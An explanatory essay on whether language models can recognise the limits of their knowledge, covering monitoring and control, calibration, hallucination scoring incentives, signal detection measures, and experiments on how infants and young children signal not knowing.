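# Whether AI models can learn to recognise the limits of their own knowledge

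## What it means to know the limits of one's knowledge

Metacognition is the ability to judge and direct one's own thinking. One part of it is knowing the limits of one's knowledge, which means being able to tell which questions one can answer correctly. Psychologists have studied this ability experimentally since the 1960s. More recently, computer scientists have begun to ask whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have anything like it, and whether they can be trained to have it. This matters in practice because a model that answers every question in the same fluent tone leaves its users to find out for themselves which answers are wrong.

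Suppose someone asks a child, an adult and a language model to name the capital of Australia. The child, who has heard of only one Australian city, immediately says "Sydney". The adult also thinks of Sydney, but suspects that this is a common mistake and says "I'm not sure." The model correctly answers "Canberra". Only the model would get a mark on a school test, but the adult's reply shows that she recognised a limit of her knowledge. She had an answer, judged that it was probably wrong, and didn't give it. The model's correct answer alone doesn't show whether it would name a city just as readily for a country whose capital it had never learned.

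Having an answer, judging whether it is right and deciding whether to give it are separate abilities. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, give the example of a witness in court. Her memory of the event may be very poor while her judgement of that memory is perfect. If the lawyers let her decline questions, she will report only the few details she has right. Another witness with an equally poor memory may be unable to tell her good details from her bad ones, so being allowed to decline will do little to improve her testimony. One can also imagine a witness who knows which details are shaky but reports them all because she is eager to please. Psychologists call it a dissociation when one ability is impaired and another is not, and some brain injuries produce one.

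### Monitoring and control

The usual names for judging and deciding are monitoring and control. The framework behind them comes from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which divides thinking into two levels. The object level does the remembering or calculating, and the meta-level holds a running model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring carries information up to the meta-level, and control carries instructions back down. *Metamemory* compares monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking gives the speaker no information about the other end of the line, so control needs monitoring to guide it. Monitoring can happen without control, but then it has no effect on the object level.

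Roughly speaking, a person who is asked a question first judges quickly whether searching her memory is worthwhile, as when a quiz contestant hits the buzzer before the answer has come to mind. If the search turns up a candidate, she compares her confidence in it with the threshold above which she is willing to answer. Below the threshold, she searches further or gives up. A wrong answer is an error of commission, and a failure to answer is an error of omission. Koriat and Goldsmith stress that the threshold depends on the stakes. A name she is 60% sure of is worth shouting out at a pub quiz but probably not worth swearing to in court. Scoring rules set these stakes numerically by fixing the points for right answers, wrong answers and silence. People can also answer more vaguely. Someone who cannot choose between Sydney and Canberra can safely say "somewhere in the south-east".

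Declining to answer is called abstention. It is selective when a person mainly declines questions she would have answered wrongly. Declining questions she would have answered correctly is over-abstention. The share of questions she answers is her coverage, which matters because anyone can avoid every error by answering nothing. A low error count is therefore not evidence of good monitoring unless we also know how many answers she withheld and what they were. Fleming and Dolan (2012) point out in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* that when a subject opts out of a trial, there is no performance to measure. To learn whether the abstentions were selective, an experimenter has to obtain the missing answers too, for instance by asking the same questions again without the option to decline.

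The scientific study of such judgements started late, in part because it looked impossible. Fleming and Dolan recount that the nineteenth-century philosopher Auguste Comte thought it paradoxical that a mind could split in two to observe itself. Hart (1965) tested these judgements in two small experiments, reported in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*. Hart asked people to predict whether they would recognise answers they could not recall, then gave them a recognition test. This kind of prediction is called a feeling of knowing. The predictions were fairly accurate, which puzzled memory theorists because people were judging something they could not bring to mind. The feeling can also mislead. Nelson and Narens mention people who feel they know the capital of Australia because they are thinking of Sydney.

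In the following decade the child psychologist John Flavell coined the words "metamemory" and "metacognition". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Flavell regarded metacognition as a form of social cognition. In his view, a child must understand that people, including herself, have minds that know some things and not others before she can judge her own knowledge. Nelson and Narens did not need this assumption, because a feedback loop between two levels can work without any concept of a mind. The disagreement persists, and it affects what counts as metacognition in a machine. On the feedback view, a program could monitor its answers without beliefs about itself.

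Memory researchers distinguish the feeling of knowing from two related judgements. A judgement of learning is a prediction, made after studying an item, of whether one will recall it later. A student relies on it when she decides to stop studying. A confidence judgement is an estimate of how likely an answer already given is to be correct. Nelson and Narens suspected that the various predictions draw on somewhat different aspects of memory, so a person or model that makes one of these judgements well may not make the others well.

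### Calibration and sensitivity

Confidence can be accurate in two ways, which *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) calls calibration and sensitivity, for both people and models. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. A well-calibrated person is right on 80% of the answers she holds with 80% confidence. Sensitivity is how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones, however high or low it is overall.

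Being well calibrated is different from being able to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. Suppose two members of a quiz team each get half the answers right. Ruth writes "50%" beside every answer. She is perfectly calibrated, but her numbers don't help a captain choose which answers to hand in. Tom writes "95%" beside every right answer and "90%" beside every wrong one. He is very overconfident, but a captain who has noticed the pattern can sort his answers perfectly. Koriat and Goldsmith describe both types, though their version of Tom uses 40% and 41%. A person can also be calibrated about a whole test without knowing which answers to trust. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* gives the example of someone who correctly believes that she got 75% of a set of face-name pairs right, which doesn't show whether she could pick out the pairs she got wrong.

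Sensitivity is more basic than calibration for deciding when to abstain. Raising the threshold to 93% compensates for Tom's overconfidence, but no threshold will help Ruth. Calibration becomes important when someone takes a stated confidence at face value. A patient who hears "90%" from a doctor will act on 90%, and Tom will answer everything if told to answer only when he is at least 80% sure.

### How a language model produces an answer

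A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Given the words "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign 90% to "Canberra", 6% to "Sydney" and the remainder to thousands of other tokens. The software that runs the model picks one token, usually a probable one, adds it to the text and applies the function again to the longer text. It repeats this many times to produce a whole answer.

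The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The model picks up facts as a by-product. Thousands of sentences about Canberra will affect the weights strongly, while a fact that appeared once may barely affect them. In both cases, the model still returns probabilities and the software still picks a token. No separate step checks whether the model has the fact, so any such check would have to happen within the calculation that produces the answer.

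Later training turns this text predictor into a model that answers questions. Developers first train the model to imitate example conversations. Then they have it produce its own answers, reward the good ones and adjust the weights to make similar answers more likely. The rewards may come from human ratings, a second model that predicts such ratings, or an automatic check of the result. This stage can teach a model to write "I don't know", but it can equally teach it to guess if a wrong guess scores no lower than an abstention. Many current models also learn to write out their working before the final answer, which lets them propose an answer, check it and reject it.

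Chatbots usually combine a model with other code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness and describes how it can pass the model's requests to tools such as a web search. If a system looks up historical events on the internet, a test no longer measures what it remembers, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) observes. For a model with a search tool, knowing the limits of its knowledge means knowing when to search, so control includes the option to search as well as to speak or stay silent.

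One way to measure a model's confidence is to look at its token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B is the model's confidence in option B. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" split the probability between them, so the probability of each can be low even when the model is confident of the fact. Steyvers and Peters describe two solutions. Researchers can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability of the token "true". They can also ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree.

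The other place is the model's own statement, such as "I'm 70% sure", which is what ordinary users see. The model generates this statement token by token, like the answer itself, and nothing in that process guarantees that the "70%" reflects the probability it gave to "Canberra". Nelson and Narens recommend treating human self-reports as a specialist in optics treats a telescope, studying its distortions rather than trusting the view as an astronomer does. Stated confidence calls for the same approach, which means comparing it with the record of right and wrong answers before relying on it.

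### Ignorance, unanswerable questions and refusals

A model may decline a question because it does not know the answer or because the question has no answer as asked. The historical record shows who came third in the competition to design Canberra, but a given model may not have learned it, in which case the best reply is to admit ignorance or look it up. Nobody can say in which year the Australian government moved from Perth to Canberra, because the government never sat in Perth. A request for the right dose of a drug is also unanswerable if it does not name the drug. The best reply to an unanswerable question is often to correct the false assumption or ask for the missing detail.

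The two cases also require different abilities. A model can spot the flaw in the Perth question by reading carefully and knowing Australian history, without any insight into its own memory. But to decline the question about the competition for the right reason, it must recognise that it doesn't know this particular fact. A test that mixes the two kinds of question can therefore credit a model with self-knowledge when it is only good at spotting faulty questions.

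Refusing a harmful request is also different from recognising a gap in one's knowledge. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may well have the information, but its developers have trained it to withhold the answer because of what someone might do with it. Such a refusal ("I can't help with that") can look much like an admission of ignorance, so a tester who counts every declined question as an abstention will confuse avoiding harm with recognising ignorance.

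Research on language models does not yet have a settled vocabulary for these ideas. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found no clear definition of metacognition in models and noted that many papers use the word for any model that reflects on its output and revises it. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, separate monitoring and control from metacognitive knowledge, which is what a system knows about its own abilities and limitations in general. The separation is useful because general self-knowledge can be mistaken for monitoring. A model that has learned that its training data end in a certain month can decline every question about later events without examining any of its answers.

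The same ambiguity affects any claim that a model has learned to recognise what it does not know. Training might improve the model's judgement of its own answers, make it more likely to act on the judgement it already had, or teach it a rule of thumb, such as declining all questions about obscure people. Each of these changes could increase the number of appropriate abstentions on a given test, but a rule about obscure people will not help with questions about chemistry. Psychologists who work with young children and with brain-damaged patients have long had to distinguish such possibilities. The question is how far language models can learn to judge their own knowledge and act on that judgement, and which findings about people help to train and evaluate models that answer when they know and abstain when they do not.

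## When abstaining is the right choice and how the skill is scored

Whether to answer a question depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that on a test a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. A person whose best answer has probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from giving it. Abstaining earns 0, so answering is the better choice only when p is greater than k/(1 + k).

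A test designer can also start from the threshold. If answering should pay only above a probability t, the penalty has to be t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% a penalty of 3, and 90% a penalty of 9. With no penalty the threshold is 0, so any answer with the slightest chance of being right is worth giving.

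When the penalty for a wrong answer is small, guessing is often still worthwhile. *No Special K!* (2007), a study of how people choose which questions to answer on the SAT, an American university entrance test, used a penalty of 0.25 points as its weaker incentive. This puts the threshold for answering at 20%, the chance that a blind guess among five options is right. A student who guesses blindly gains nothing on average, but one who can rule out a single option has a 25% chance and should guess.

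The rule refers to the true probability of being right, which nobody knows while answering. People and models have to use their confidence instead, and if that confidence is too high, they can follow the rule and still lose points.

### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a widely discussed explanation of hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. It argues that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable, and that the usual way of grading models then discourages developers from removing them because it doesn't penalise wrong answers.

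A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the best a model can do is give each of the 365 dates an equal chance, which is perfectly calibrated. But the software still picks one date, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The answer looks confident because it doesn't show the even spread, which was the sign that the model didn't know.

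Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result by comparing generating statements with sorting statements into valid and invalid. In the sorting task, half the statements come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can do the sorting if a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods.

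Sorting mistakes then translate into generated errors. Suppose the sorter accepts a tenth of the falsehoods. Each of these has a probability above 1/E, and there are E/10 of them, so the model must generate one of them at least a tenth of the time. Rejecting valid statements has a similar effect. A calibrated model puts about as much probability below the cut-off as the training text does, and the valid statements down there can hold only a little of it, so the rest falls on falsehoods. Adding the two effects gives

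model's error rate ≥ 2 × (sorter's error rate) − V/E − δ.

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the probabilities that the model and the training text assign to statements above the cut-off. For unseen birthdays, the sorter does no better than chance, V/E is tiny, and the model is almost always wrong.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how many facts are missing from the training text. If many of the birthdays in a sample turned up only once, many others probably didn't turn up at all. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The main correction lowers this bound by about 12 percentage points with a million training examples, but by only half a point with a billion.

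The proof needs δ to be small, which is a weak form of calibration. Kalai and colleagues expect this after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Later training can undo this calibration. They describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it looks up answers to a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It would predict ordinary text very badly, but developers can still move a pretrained model some way towards it.

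Models can make errors because they lack a good method, as well as because they don't know an arbitrary fact. In ten separate trials in 2025, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells out its working, reliably gave the correct answer of one. DeepSeek-V3's errors came from its method, so more facts would not have helped.

The second half of the argument is that later training leaves so much guessing in place because developers compare models on public tests, most of which mark answers simply right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" could still score below a fluent answer containing falsehoods. With a threshold of 0, a model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure. OpenAI's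 *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper, gives an example in which a model that gets 24% of questions right and 75% wrong outranks one that gets 22% right and 26% wrong.

Kalai and colleagues propose that mainstream tests penalise wrong answers by t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in each question's instructions. If the penalty were hidden, a cautious model would do best under some values and a bold one under others, whereas a model given the threshold can adapt to it. Testers can then check whether the model answers more selectively as the threshold rises, without asking it to state its confidence as a percentage. Anyone applying the scheme should recalculate the penalties, because the paper lists 2 points for the 75% threshold but its formula gives 3.

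### Objections to the argument

The proof about pretraining is sound under its assumptions, but it does not show how much of the guessing by finished chatbots comes from grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating them experimentally. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations affect models indirectly, because developers choose training methods and models partly by their test scores. The argument shows that a model built to maximise those scores would guess, but finding out how much less today's models would guess under different scoring requires changing the scoring and measuring the result.

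Another objection, raised in *Innovation* (2026), is that an earlier version of the theory has no separate notion of truth. In that version, which Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, a statement counts as a fact if the source documents could contain it, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a true sentence that is absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 paper largely avoids this problem by dividing statements into valid and erroneous from the start. It still assumes that the training text contains only valid statements, but dropping this assumption should lead to more errors, since models also repeat errors in their training text.

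In *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*, the newsletter writer russabbott objects that penalising confident errors makes little sense, because language models learn to produce fluent text and were never meant to tell valid statements from invalid ones. This describes pretraining fairly and fits the first half of the argument, but it leaves out the later stage, in which developers already reward models for correct answers. Adding a penalty for wrong answers changes the size of the reward and requires no new kind of training.

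According to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, University of Sheffield lecturer Wei Xing argues that the proposed changes could greatly increase costs and that users may abandon a chatbot that keeps admitting ignorance. This is a reason to doubt that companies will adopt the remedy, but it doesn't affect the reasoning about what current tests encourage. Users' preferences also affect the choice of threshold, so a company whose users mind abstentions more than errors will choose a low t, while a hospital will choose a high one. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in each setting, but consider this impractical for general tests.

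Giving models a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because guessing still raises the expected score on a right-or-wrong test whenever the search finds nothing useful. A more serious limitation is that the scheme has categories only for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and none for a deliberately vague answer such as "sometime in autumn". Goldsmith and Koriat's (2008) account of how people report memories includes both the choice of whether to answer and the choice of how precise to be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the gap and defend their three categories as an improvement on just right and wrong.

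### How monitoring and incentives determine what people report

A penalty can make people or models more cautious, but caution is useful only if they can tell which of their answers are probably wrong. In Koriat and Goldsmith's framework for human memory, a person reports only the answers that reach her confidence threshold. Her quantity score is the share of all questions that she answers correctly, and her accuracy score is the share of her reported answers that are correct. A witness who names three of the five people present, and nobody else, achieves 60% quantity and 100% accuracy. If she also names someone who wasn't there, her accuracy drops to 75% and her quantity stays the same.

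When people must answer every question, accuracy and quantity are equal. When they can withhold answers, the quantity they lose by raising accuracy depends on their confidence threshold. One of Koriat and Goldsmith's simulations involves a perfectly calibrated person who gets half her answers right and uses eleven confidence levels, from 0 to 100%, equally often. With a threshold of 50%, she withholds mostly wrong answers, so her accuracy rises from 50% to 75% while her quantity falls only to 41%. Raising the threshold to 80% makes her withhold more answers, most of them right, so her accuracy rises to 90% but her quantity falls to 25%.

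How much she loses also depends on her monitoring. With perfect monitoring, she would reach 100% accuracy without withholding any correct answers. But if her confidence were unrelated to whether she was right, screening by it would make her withhold some correct answers and leave her accuracy at 50%.

Koriat and Goldsmith tested the framework on 71 students, who answered 60 general-knowledge questions. The students first had to answer every question and rate their confidence. They then retook the test for money, with the option to skip questions. Some gained one shekel for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, which makes the ideal confidence threshold for answering 50%. Others gained one and lost ten, which makes it 91%. The students' actual thresholds, estimated from which answers they withheld, averaged 61% and 84%, so they adjusted to the stakes in the right direction but not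 far enough. Among those who wrote their own answers, accuracy rose from 47% when they had to answer everything to 76% under the small penalty and 88% under the large one.

These gains came almost entirely from screening, since only about 1% of answers changed between the two rounds. A threshold on confidence correctly predicted 92% of decisions to report or withhold. Confidence was a better predictor of whether people reported an answer than of whether the answer was correct, so they trusted it more than its accuracy justified.

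A second experiment gave 30 students a mix of ordinary questions and deceptive ones, which many people answer confidently but wrongly. For example, many people name Mozart or Beethoven as the composer of the "Unfinished Symphony", which Schubert wrote. The students used similar confidence thresholds for both kinds of question. On deceptive questions, the option to skip raised accuracy only from 12% to 21%, far below the 50% needed to break even. On a set of other questions that was equally hard when students had to answer everything, it raised accuracy from 11% to 63%.

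The comparison is informative because knowledge and thresholds were about the same and only monitoring differed much. It also shows a limit to what better grading can achieve. The students had a financial reason to avoid errors and tried to, yet they lost money on the deceptive questions. Penalising errors would help just as little with a language model whose confidence is unrelated to whether it is right.

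### Measuring monitoring separately from caution

Signal detection theory provides the standard tools for separating good monitoring from mere caution. It is a mathematical account of how well an observer tells two states apart, however readily she reports one of them. In a type-1 task, the observer distinguishes states of the world, such as whether a tone sounded. In a type-2 task, she distinguishes her own right answers from her wrong ones.

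Two hypothetical language models, A and B, each get 60 of 100 questions right. Both have to answer every question and add either "I know" or "I'm not sure". Model A adds "I know" to 54 of its right answers and 12 of its wrong ones, while Model B adds it to 57 right answers and 32 wrong ones.

The type-2 hit rate is the share of right answers marked "I know", which is 54/60 or 0.90 for A and 57/60 or 0.95 for B. The type-2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers marked "I know", which is 12/40 or 0.30 for A and 32/40 or 0.80 for B. B's slightly higher hit rate comes with a much higher false-alarm rate because B uses "I know" freely.

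Type-2 d′ (pronounced "d-prime") combines the two rates. It converts each into a position on the bell curve, written z, and subtracts:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

For A this is 1.28 − (−0.52), or about 1.8. For B it is 1.64 − 0.84, or about 0.8. A value of 0 means that "I know" was no more common on right answers than on wrong ones. By this measure, A is much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, although both have the same amount of knowledge.

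The subtraction removes the effect of caution only if confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers form bell curves of equal width. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, measured the ratio of the widths in four small language models and found values from 0.78 to 1.18. With a ratio of 0.78, moving from A's false-alarm rate to B's by changing the threshold alone would lower d′ by about 0.3, a noticeable distortion but much smaller than the gap of 1.0 between A and B.

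If a model gives graded confidence, evaluators can avoid this assumption. They move the threshold from high to low, plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each step and measure the area under the curve. The area equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation. With only two confidence levels, A's area is 0.80 and B's is about 0.58.

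These figures describe monitoring. What it is worth depends on the penalty. Suppose each model now gives an answer only where it would add "I know", and otherwise abstains:

| Policy | No penalty | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A answers only when it "knows" | 54 | 42 | 18 | −54 |
| B answers only when it "knows" | 57 | 25 | −39 | −231 |
| Either model answers everything | 60 | 20 | −60 | −300 |

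With no penalty, the best policy is to answer everything, and B beats A because it withholds fewer right answers. At t = 0.75, where each error loses 3 points, the ranking reverses completely. A overtakes B once the penalty exceeds 0.15 points per error, equivalent to a threshold of only 13%. At t = 0.9, even A would score better by never answering, because its "I know" answers are right 82% of the time, below the 90% threshold. To gain points at that threshold, A would need a finer scale of confidence to pick out the answers most likely to be right.

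Choosing one value of t is somewhat arbitrary. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) instead average the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. They assume that the user trusts the model's stated confidence, s, and accepts the answer whenever s is at least t. A right answer then earns s points, and a wrong one earns s + ln(1 − s). A wrong answer therefore loses about 0.2 points at 50% confidence, 1.4 at 90% and 3.6 at 99%. A model maximises its expected score by stating its true probability of being right.

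An average of this kind rewards calibration as well as sensitivity. Ruth, the quiz player who writes "50%" beside every answer and is right half the time, would score 0.15 per question. Tom, who writes "95%" beside his right answers and "90%" beside his wrong ones, would score −0.23, even though his right answers can be told from his wrong ones by his numbers and Ruth's can't. If his captain reads "95%" as near certainty and "90%" as zero, Tom's score rises to almost 0.5, the maximum for anyone who is right half the time. The measure therefore suits a model whose users see its raw confidence, but it is less suited to testing whether the model can recognise its errors.

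### Why the scores still depend on the task

Comparing A with B is relatively simple because both got 60 questions right. When two models differ in how well they do the task, both type-2 d′ and the area under the curve can differ for that reason alone. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, explain that the evidence available for answering also limits the evidence available for judging the answer. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, someone who sorts sentences into two categories and uses all her evidence when rating her confidence will have a type-2 area of 0.66 if she is right 69% of the time, and 0.80 if she is right 84% of the time. The higher score looks like better monitoring but comes only from having clearer evidence.

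The correlation between confidence and correctness also depends on the format of the test. In Koriat and Goldsmith's first experiment, it was 0.87 for students who wrote their own answers and 0.68 for those who chose among five options. A lucky guess counts as a right answer on a multiple-choice test, and nobody can tell in advance which guesses will be lucky.

Psychologists designed meta-d′ to correct for task performance. It estimates how good at the task an ideal observer would have to be to produce a person's confidence ratings. Meta-d′ has the same units as ordinary type-1 d′, so researchers can divide it by d′. A ratio of 1 means that the person's confidence uses all the evidence behind her answers, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it is only as informative as an ideal observer's would be with half her d′. The correction is imperfect. Servajean and Servajean cite recent work in which the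 ratio still varied with task performance and with people's general tendency to be confident, and the calculation relies on the theory's assumptions about how the evidence is distributed.

Meta-d′ also requires a choice between two alternatives, such as "positive" or "negative". An open question like "Who composed the Unfinished Symphony?" doesn't offer two alternatives, so there is no type-1 d′ to divide by. Treating "right" and "wrong" as the alternatives doesn't solve this, according to Cacioli, who had used the ratio on open questions in an earlier version of the same study. Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio stays close to 1 however good the monitoring is.

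Cacioli's replacement measures how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right, as a fraction of the initial uncertainty. It works for any kind of question. On this measure, A's "I know" removes about 30% of the uncertainty and B's about 4%. Dividing by the initial uncertainty adjusts for the overall share of right answers but not for the mix of questions, so a test made up of very easy and nearly impossible questions will make almost any model's monitoring look good.

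All these measures also depend on answers being marked correctly. Cacioli first reported that the least accurate of the four models had the most informative confidence. He then found that the automatic marker had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it failed to detect right answers inside longer sentences. After the correction, the model that had ranked first dropped to third.

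## Experiments on how young children show that they do not know

A one-year-old cannot say whether she knows something, so psychologists infer her confidence from how long she searches for a toy, whether she changes her mind and when she turns to a parent for help. Older preschoolers can press a button to skip a question, and from about age three children can answer the question "Do you know?" Children do well on the wordless tests long before they do well on most spoken ones. The spoken tests may fail to detect an ability that children already have, or the wordless tests may not measure knowledge of one's own mind at all.

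### Searching, changing one's mind and asking for help

Search time can measure an infant's confidence in her choice of box if she can't tell from the box whether she chose correctly. Goupil and Kouider (2016), in *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, tested 29 infants aged 18 months this way. An experimenter hid a toy in one of two boxes, drew a curtain for 3, 6, 9 or 12 seconds, and asked the infant to point to where the toy was. The infant then received the box she had chosen, but the toy lay in a pocket she couldn't reach, so even the right box felt empty. Infants still searched longer in the right box than in the wrong one. The type-2 area under the curve, which is unaffected by how long an infant generally searches, was also above chance.

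A simpler explanation is that an infant who remembers the toy's location well points correctly and searches longer without judging her choice. If so, search times should have fallen as the delay grew and memories faded. Goupil and Kouider found no such fall. Search times differed between right and wrong choices only after the 3-second delay, the one delay after which infants pointed correctly more often than chance. This is fairly weak evidence against the simpler explanation, because with only eight trials per infant, the experiment could have missed a modest fall in search time.

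In a second experiment, 22 infants of the same age sometimes received a box they couldn't open. They could either ask a parent to open it or reach for the other box. After a 3-second delay, but not after a 12-second one, they stuck with their first choice more often when it was right. Whatever signal the infants were using could guide a new decision as well as how much effort they put into the old one.

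The third experiment tested 55 infants aged 12 months, who are too young to point reliably. A face flashed on the left or right of a screen, and after a pause it reappeared in the same place. When the flash was long enough for infants to see, those who had looked to the correct side waited there longer than those who had looked to the wrong side. Electrodes on the scalp also recorded a larger negative voltage after wrong looks than after right ones. Adults produce a similar signal, the error-related negativity, about a tenth of a second after a mistake, but the infants' signal took about four times as long to appear. The infants did not show the later positive signal that adults produce when they consciously notice a mistake, although eye movements may have hidden it.

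In *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016) played a similar hiding game with 80 infants aged 20 months. On some trials the experimenter hid the toy behind a curtain, so the infants couldn't know where it was. Half the infants had learned during training that they could turn to their parent for help. The parents of the other half did not respond.

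When they pointed to a box, infants who could ask for help were right 66% of the time, compared with 56% for infants who couldn't ask. They asked more often when they hadn't seen the hiding. When they had seen it, they asked more often after longer delays. Even on trials where infants had seen the hiding, those who could ask were more accurate, at 69% against 57%. They were more accurate because they gave fewer wrong answers, while correct answers made up about the same share of all trials in both groups.

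That last result is a little surprising. An infant who has forgotten where the toy is will still guess correctly half the time, so asking for help instead should reduce her right answers as much as her wrong ones. The infants asked only once or twice each on average, so the drop in right answers may have been too small to detect. Playing with a responsive parent may also have made them more attentive, which would have made up for the lost guesses.

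Fourteen of the 40 infants who could ask for help never did. They were right 56% of the time, the same as infants without the option, while those who asked were right 72% of the time. Infants who never ask may be overconfident, which is a failure of monitoring, or they may notice their uncertainty but not act on it, which is a failure of control. They may also not understand that they can ask.

### Skipping hard questions

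Slightly older children can follow a story that gives them a reason to ask for help. In *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, Beran, Decker and colleagues (2012) adapted a test in which monkeys sort easy and difficult images and can decline any of them. Seventeen children, aged about four and a half on average, sorted birthday presents for two cartoon mice. Blue presents went to one mouse and pink ones to the other, but the wrapping came in 20 shades between the two colours. A child who was unsure could give the present to a Helper, who passed it on to the right mouse.

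Children used the Helper most for the middle shades, which they found hardest to sort. But they used it across roughly the middle third of the range, including for some shades that were not especially difficult, and were less precise than adults and monkeys in similar tests. They also saw a happy or sad face after every present they delivered themselves, so over about 76 trials a child could have learned that purplish presents led to sad faces and avoided them for that reason.

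Bernard, Proust and Clément (2015), in *Procedural Metacognition and False Belief Understanding in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, avoided this problem by giving no feedback. They showed 82 children twelve coarsely pixelated pictures of familiar things, such as a cat or a car. The children pressed a green button if they knew what a picture showed and a red one to skip it. The experimenter then showed all the pictures again and asked the children to name each one, which revealed what they would have answered for the pictures they had skipped.

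The children accepted about half of the pictures and named 71% of these correctly. They were right on only 7% of the pictures they had skipped. Their abstentions were therefore highly selective, and they rarely skipped pictures they could name. Three-year-olds did about as well as five-year-olds. However, this does not require much insight, because when a picture is too blurred for any name to come to mind, a child can skip it without estimating how likely an answer is to be right.

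### The first "I don't know"

Children begin to communicate ignorance at around two. In *Gesture and Meta-Ignorance*, Bartz, Rowe and colleagues (2017) studied 64 children aged 14 to 42 months and found that they turned up their palms to express ignorance before they did so in speech. *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems* reports that a fifth of the children had made this gesture by 22 months and almost half by 42 months. The words "I don't know" appeared between 22 and 26 months and then quickly became more common.

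These expressions are hard to interpret. In *How toddlers make decisions under uncertainty*, the psychologist Simona Ghetti describes wondering whether a toddler who responded this way knew that she didn't know where she was, or had learned to do it whenever something went wrong. A child could pick up the phrase from adults as a way to end a conversation, just as she picks up "bye-bye".

If saying "I don't know" helped children to monitor their memory, toddlers who said it often should later be better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Leckey, Selmeczy and Ghetti (2025), in *Two-year-olds' visual exploration of response options during memory decisions predicts metamemory monitoring*, tested this along with other possible precursors. They showed pictures to 176 children aged 25 to 34 months, then asked them to pick the old picture from pairs of one old and one new. As a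 group, the toddlers did no better than chance. Yet when they looked at such pairs without having to choose, they looked longer at the new picture, so they did remember the old ones but had difficulty using that memory to make a choice.

A year later, 157 of the children did a similar test and pointed to one of three drawings to show how sure they were of each answer. Children who had looked back and forth between the two pictures more often at age two showed a larger difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. The relationship was modest. A toddler one standard deviation above average in this kind of looking was later about a quarter of a standard deviation above average in that difference, other things being equal. How often toddlers looked back and forth when they had no choice to make did not predict the difference in confidence.

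Parents' reports of how often their toddler said "I don't know" did not predict it either. Leckey and colleagues suggest that comparing the pictures gives toddlers practice in noticing which memories are strong and which are weak, even if the comparing is not metacognitive. As a group, the three-year-olds were hardly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so the study is about differences between individuals at an age when this ability is only beginning to appear.

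### The partial-ignorance task

In a partial-ignorance task, the experimenter shows a child two toys, such as a pig and a ball, and has her name them. The experimenter then hides one of the toys in a box behind a screen, removes the screen and asks, "Do you know now which toy is inside or do you not know?" The child knows that the box holds one of the two toys but not which one, so the correct answer is that she does not know. If she says she knows or names a toy, the experimenter asks whether she really knows or is just guessing.

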